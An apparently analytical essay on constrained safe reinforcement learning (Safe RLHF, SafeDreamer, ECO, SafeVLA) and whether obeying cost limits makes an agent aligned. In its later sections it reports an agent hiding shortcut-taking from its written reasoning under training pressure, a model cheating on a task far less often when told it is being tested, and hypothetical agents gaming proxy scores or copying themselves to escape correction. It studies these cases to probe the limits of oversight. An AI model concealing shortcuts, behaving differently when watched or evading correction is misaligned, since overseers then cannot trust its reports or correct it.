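Ordinary RLHF learns one score from people's choices, so annotators must weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgment. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer follows the request more fully, but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues instead asked annotators to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, where safe meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

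The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, it estimates the chance that an annotator finds y₁ more helpful as

σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. A cost model C learns from the harm rankings in the same way, with the more harmful answer getting the higher score. Rankings alone can't show where harm begins, since both answers may be safe or both unsafe. The training loss for a pair therefore has two further terms:

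−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an answer labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The extra terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

Dai and colleagues would ideally require C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

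maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce its limit on average cost, as SafeDreamer does, and the setting d makes the limit stricter. Limiting the average gives less protection in Safe RLHF than in Safety-Gymnasium, where costs are never negative, because harmless answers have negative costs that can offset harmful ones. With d = 0, for example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 satisfy the constraint. A larger d requires a lower average but still permits such offsetting.

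The team applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. It also balanced the two aims better than a version trained with fixed weights on reward and cost.

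*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that take images as well as text. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier λ, which keeps λ above zero, and uses a moving average of recent costs to decide how far to adjust it. The paper reports that this improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the constraint or apply it after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit, and aims to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

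Huang and colleagues cite Safe RLHF as an example of safe reinforcement learning applied to the "safety alignment" of language models. They use the same phrase for getting a robot to behave safely on a new task, so for them it covers much of what constrained training already does. In one sentence of their conclusion, and without an experiment, they also propose using constrained optimization to study the safety of language models "from the perspective of *LLMs as World Models*". Safe RLHF's cost model scores a finished answer, whereas SafeDreamer predicts the costs that will follow from an action. A language model that could predict the consequences of its actions might similarly let an agent plan around harm.

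### Robots that follow instructions

The group has also applied constraints to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train such a model in a CMDP. Borong Zhang, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, who wrote SafeDreamer with Huang, worked on it, but Huang did not. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the setup as maximizing task return while keeping each of several costs within its own limit.

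The SafeVLA method provokes a wide range of unsafe behavior, constrains the model against it, and tests the trained model in targeted scenarios. This is close to the opposite of safe exploration, because the method seeks out violations during training so that the finished policy can avoid them. On tasks where a robot moves around and handles objects, *SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in safety cost and a 3.85% gain in task performance.

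Later papers question whether a limit on average cost is enough to keep a robot safe. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to stop a bad action once the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) says that the penalties used in such training often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method learns to estimate which situations are still safe, then trains for reward inside that region and for recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* cut safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA.

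*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closest to combining SafeVLA with the idea behind SafeDreamer. It trains a vision-language-action model under constraints, using a video world model to predict the safety costs of the robot's actions. These costs depend on the instruction as well as the scene, whereas most earlier world-model methods used a cost fixed in advance.

### What the group means by alignment

The group's survey *AI Alignment* (2023), with Jiaming Ji as first author, defines the aim of alignment as building AI systems that "behave in line with human intentions and values". It breaks this aim down into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It also divides the work into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment trains systems to be aligned, including by learning from feedback and learning to cope when conditions differ from those in training. Backward alignment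 gathers evidence about whether systems are aligned, which the survey calls assurance, and governs them accordingly.

Safe RLHF fits best under learning from feedback, since human judgments train both its reward and its cost. SafeVLA's targeted tests are a form of assurance. SafeDreamer is harder to place because the simulator's designers define its costs and its training uses no human feedback. Huang and colleagues cite the survey in their opening sentence when they describe the challenge of preventing unsafe situations, which is much narrower than acting on human intentions and values. A cost limit can help people control what a system does, but it doesn't make the system's decisions easier to interpret.

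## Who writes the cost function, and does obeying it make an agent aligned?

If people can't inspect an agent's reasons, the case for trusting a constrained agent has to rest on its costs. That case needs four premises:

1. People can write the harms they want to prevent as costs.
2. The agent estimates those costs correctly.
3. The limit captures what people want.
4. An agent that keeps the limit in training will also keep it in new situations.

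If any of them is false, an agent can comply with its limit and still do harm.

### Harms left off the list

In level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's goal task, hitting the vase has no cost. A better multiplier or world model wouldn't protect the vase, because nothing in the training data marks it as important. Designers can easily add a cost for the vase, but they can only penalize a harm after someone notices it. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025), Chua, Wang and Yao object that safe reinforcement learning often assumes designers know every safety constraint beforehand, which is unrealistic in complex settings.

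Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, takes the objection further in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He criticizes a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that Huang and colleagues cite in *SafeDreamer*. LeCun's agent has a world model, a fixed module that computes its "discomfort" in present or predicted states, and a critic that learns to predict later discomfort. The agent acts to keep discomfort low over the long run. LeCun suggests that the module could include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company. Byrnes argues that nobody knows what code to put in the module to make a capable agent care about people or stay under their control.

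In his example, people score video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether those humans are joyful or in pain, and whether they are praising the robot. A network then learns to predict a weighted average of the scores. An agent that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin drips might score very well, because the scores cover joy and pain but not freedom or health.

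LeCun's agent minimizes its cost, while a CMDP agent only has to keep its cost below a limit, but neither design penalizes harms left out of the cost function. How much that matters depends on what the agent can do. In a later post, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that programmers can usually train an agent, watch it misbehave, switch it off and correct its objective. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan around those corrections. The missing vase cost is an ordinary bug in a small robot on a flat floor, but his objection applies to agents whose first serious mistake might be irreversible.

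*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the problems Byrnes raises.

### Limits in physical units

Rewards can leave things out too, so the fairer question is whether a limit is easier to write than a reward that produces the same behavior. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues argue that it is, working on tasks relevant to video-game characters. With reward alone, a designer has to guess a formula, train the character, check the result and usually start again. Even a correct formula may fail, because training doesn't always find the best policy for it. Roy and colleagues propose writing the behavioral requirements as constraints and using Lagrange multipliers to set the weights.

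*ECO* tests a similar idea on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimeters tall. Huang and colleagues measured energy by adding up the power of the leg motors, calculated at each joint as the absolute value of torque times speed. They first put a fixed energy penalty in the reward and trained with PPO, trying nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1. None gave a satisfactory balance. Low weights didn't reduce energy use, and high ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling.

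They then replaced the penalty with a limit of 60 joules over 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 meters per second, an average of 2.5 watts. Across ten random seeds, energy use settled at the limit and episodes stayed close to full length. The table compares the finished policy with PPO and with model predictive control (MPC), which plans movements from a physical model of the robot. Gazebo is a simulator the team did not use for training.

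| Test | Limit (watts) | ECO | PPO | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo, target 0.10 m/s | 2.5 | 2.37 | 3.15 | 9.27 |
| Gazebo, target 0.15 m/s | 2.9 | 2.97 | 4.39 | 9.92 |
| Gazebo, target 0.20 m/s | 3.3 | 3.51 | 5.18 | 10.86 |
| Real robot, about 0.12 m/s | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3.91 | 9.12 |

The real robot used less than half as much power with ECO as with PPO, and less than a fifth as much as with MPC. These figures are averages over ten 10-second runs, which the team selected so that the robot's walking speed was similar under all three methods. In simulation, the robot withstood pushes about as well with ECO as with PPO, so it didn't save energy by becoming easier to knock over.

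### What people still had to tune

PPO used about 100 joules, so Huang and colleagues tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60 as the best compromise between energy and stability. They set separate limits of 70 and 80 joules for the two faster speeds. Trying five limits was only modestly less work than trying nine weights, though a limit in joules is easier to interpret. The multiplier needed little tuning, since energy use ended near 60 joules even when its step size varied from 0.001 to 0.1.

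The constraint formula in *ECO* discounts energy by a factor of 0.90 at every time step. At 100 time steps a second, energy used one second later counts for almost nothing. The 60-joule limit is an undiscounted total, so it has its ordinary physical meaning only if the training code compares it with an undiscounted sum.

The reward still contained twelve terms with fixed weights, covering things such as speed, posture and foot clearance. One term penalized self-collision, when parts of the robot's body hit each other. This is probably the closest thing to a safety rule in the design, but it was handled with a fixed penalty in the reward, the method that constraints are meant to replace.

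Huang and colleagues tried to turn self-collision, foot clearance and the speed of the feet on contact into constraints, in addition to the original two, energy and symmetry. With all five, episodes became much shorter, and none of the three methods they tried brought self-collisions within the limit. Results improved as they removed constraints, and the original two worked best. They couldn't drop symmetry too, because the robot walked unnaturally with only an energy limit.

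They suggest several reasons why the method had trouble with five constraints. Training may be slower for costs with small numerical values. Joint angles don't directly show whether two parts of the body are touching. A humanoid also has fewer ways to stay balanced than a four-legged robot, for which other teams have used more constraints successfully. Rescaling the costs, for example, may fix some of this. But a method that depends on listing harms needs to handle long lists.

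### Costs from search and from examples

Designers can use a program to help write the cost function. In *AutoCost* (2023), He, Zhao and Liu used an evolutionary search to find an additional cost function. They trained agents with the original cost, the new one or the sum of both. On its own, the new cost eliminated many more violations than the original, which only marked unsafe steps. It still didn't produce a violation-free policy, possibly because the search had assumed that the agent would train on both costs together.

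This is useful evidence that the best cost for training may differ from the cost that defines a violation. An agent may learn more from a cost that rises as it approaches a hazard than from one that appears only when it enters. But He and colleagues still counted violations with the original cost, so if the starting list leaves out the vase, nothing in the search would lead to adding it.

Chua and colleagues try to infer a reward and one or more cost functions from text examples of good and bad behavior. In a text game, a bad example might be a sequence of commands that ends with the player drinking poison. In a conversation, it might be a wrong answer followed by an insult. They then train a policy with a Lagrange multiplier for each learned cost.

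They tested it in a small text-based navigation game in which the dangerous areas could move. The learned constraints led to fewer violations after the areas moved. This is encouraging, but they present it as a proof of concept, and a danger zone that moves is much easier to handle than a new kind of danger. People also still choose the examples. If none of the bad ones involves a broken vase, the program has to guess from other kinds of damage that vases matter.

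### Plans that exploit a wrong estimate

Even with a complete list, an agent that plans ahead acts on predicted costs. In their survey of the risks, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that planning can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. If its model loses track of the obstacle, the planner may choose that path because it looks clear, and the robot may not have time to stop.

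Searching through many plans makes this worse, as a rough calculation shows. SafeDreamer's planner draws 500 action sequences at a time. Suppose 100 of them take a shortcut through a hazard, and the cost predictor has an independent 2% chance of missing the hazard in each. The chance that at least one unsafe plan passes the cost test is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The planner ranks the passing plans by reward, so a shortcut would come out near the top, and the next round would draw more plans like it. The robot could then enter the hazard even though the predictor catches 98% of such shortcuts.

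Byrnes makes the same argument about two parts of LeCun's agent: the scoring network might give a strange situation a good score, and the critic might wrongly predict that a strange plan will lead to a good score. He imagines an agent that gives good scores to videos of happy people and then discovers that certain distorted textures score even better. The agent's own search for low-cost plans also finds these errors, so no outside attacker is needed.

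A robot like SafeDreamer's can learn from its mistakes. If it enters a hazard, the simulator reports the real cost, the predictor trains on it, and the multiplier rises. This works when the robot can survive its mistakes and something records them accurately. Byrnes points out that a correction afterward would come too late for some plans, such as an agent copying itself to another computer.

Constraints can also reduce the pressure on an unreliable score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two automatic scores. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent. As training pushed up either score, a separate measure of quality first improved and then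 got worse. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point, and one of their methods stops there:

maximize α₁J₁(π) + α₂J₂(π), subject to J₁(π) ≤ θ₁ and J₂(π) ≤ θ₂

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two scores for policy π, α₁ and α₂ are fixed weights, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the proxy points. Unlike SafeDreamer's constraints, which limit harm, these limit reward. Other versions require each score to reach its proxy point and stay there. Keeping the scores in their useful range improved results on the separate measure.

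Finding the proxy points requires a measure that people trust more than the scores. Moskovitz and colleagues repeatedly checked against such a measure during training. For convenience, they used an average of other automatic text measures instead of human judges. The best stopping point for one score also depended on the other, so they couldn't set the two limits separately. The method can protect against a flawed score only if someone can tell when the score has stopped being useful.

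### Keeping a limit without sharing its purpose

Even if the list is complete and every estimate is right, the limit may poorly express what people want, because an agent gains nothing by staying well below it. In *ECO*, energy use settled at 60 joules during training. A finer search could find policies that walked steadily on about 50, which anyone who wanted to save energy would prefer.

A designer can lower the limit, though very low limits can keep an agent from learning its task. The designer can also keep a small penalty on costs below the limit, but then has a weight to tune again. Either change may improve the agent's behavior, but neither gives it the reason for the limit. A person who knew that the 60-joule limit was meant to save the battery would use more energy to step out of a child's way, and less when the battery was nearly empty.

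Huang and colleagues describe a mild version of this problem. A robot can save energy on a flat floor by lifting its feet only slightly, but it has to lift them higher to climb stairs. They propose relaxing the energy limit when the robot expects stairs, which is sensible but means people have to write another exception.

Training against a visible sign of bad behavior can also teach a system to hide the sign. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from work on the Gemini 4 Argon language model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

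Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

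This was a penalty with no separate cost limit, not a CMDP, so it doesn't show that constrained training fails in the same way. But a cost function that penalized the same words would give the model the same incentive to leave them out. The risk depends on where the cost comes from. Safety-Gymnasium calculates costs from the true state of the simulation, so a robot can't hide a collision. Safe RLHF uses a learned model to score text, so a harmful answer can get a low cost if that model doesn't detect the harm.

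### Compliance in new situations

A limit can carry over, at least approximately, to a new situation that resembles the old one. *ECO*'s policies stayed below their energy limits in the simulator used for training. In Gazebo, another simulator, they exceeded the limits by about 3% and 6% at the two faster speeds. At the fastest, the robot walked at 0.216 meters per second against a target of 0.2, which may explain part of the excess. The real robot stayed under 2.5 watts on average, and an excess of a few percent would have done little harm.

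Byrnes raises a harder case, the difference between agents that value cooperation for its own sake and agents that cooperate because it serves some other goal. If cooperation serves that other goal in 95% of situations, both kinds of agent behave the same way in those situations, but they may behave differently in the remaining 5%. A CMDP compares policies only by their expected reward and cost, so it doesn't distinguish between the agents' motives. Two agents with identical training records could have learned different reasons for avoiding hazards.

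A capable agent could keep a cost limit in tests partly because it recognizes them as tests, so a good record deserves some suspicion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that raises this possibility. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it did not test constrained training.

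These objections matter much less if a cost limit is one safeguard among several. Wang and colleagues divide a system built around a world model into six stages, from collecting data to learning from feedback. They list SafeDreamer as a defense at the stage where the agent evaluates and chooses plans. Shielding belongs to the next stage, where it can block a bad plan that passed the cost test. But shielding will miss the same harms as the cost function if its designers worked from the same list of harms. Testers therefore need a way to judge an agent without relying on its cost function, even if they only watch recordings of the robot for harms such as a vase knocked to the floor.
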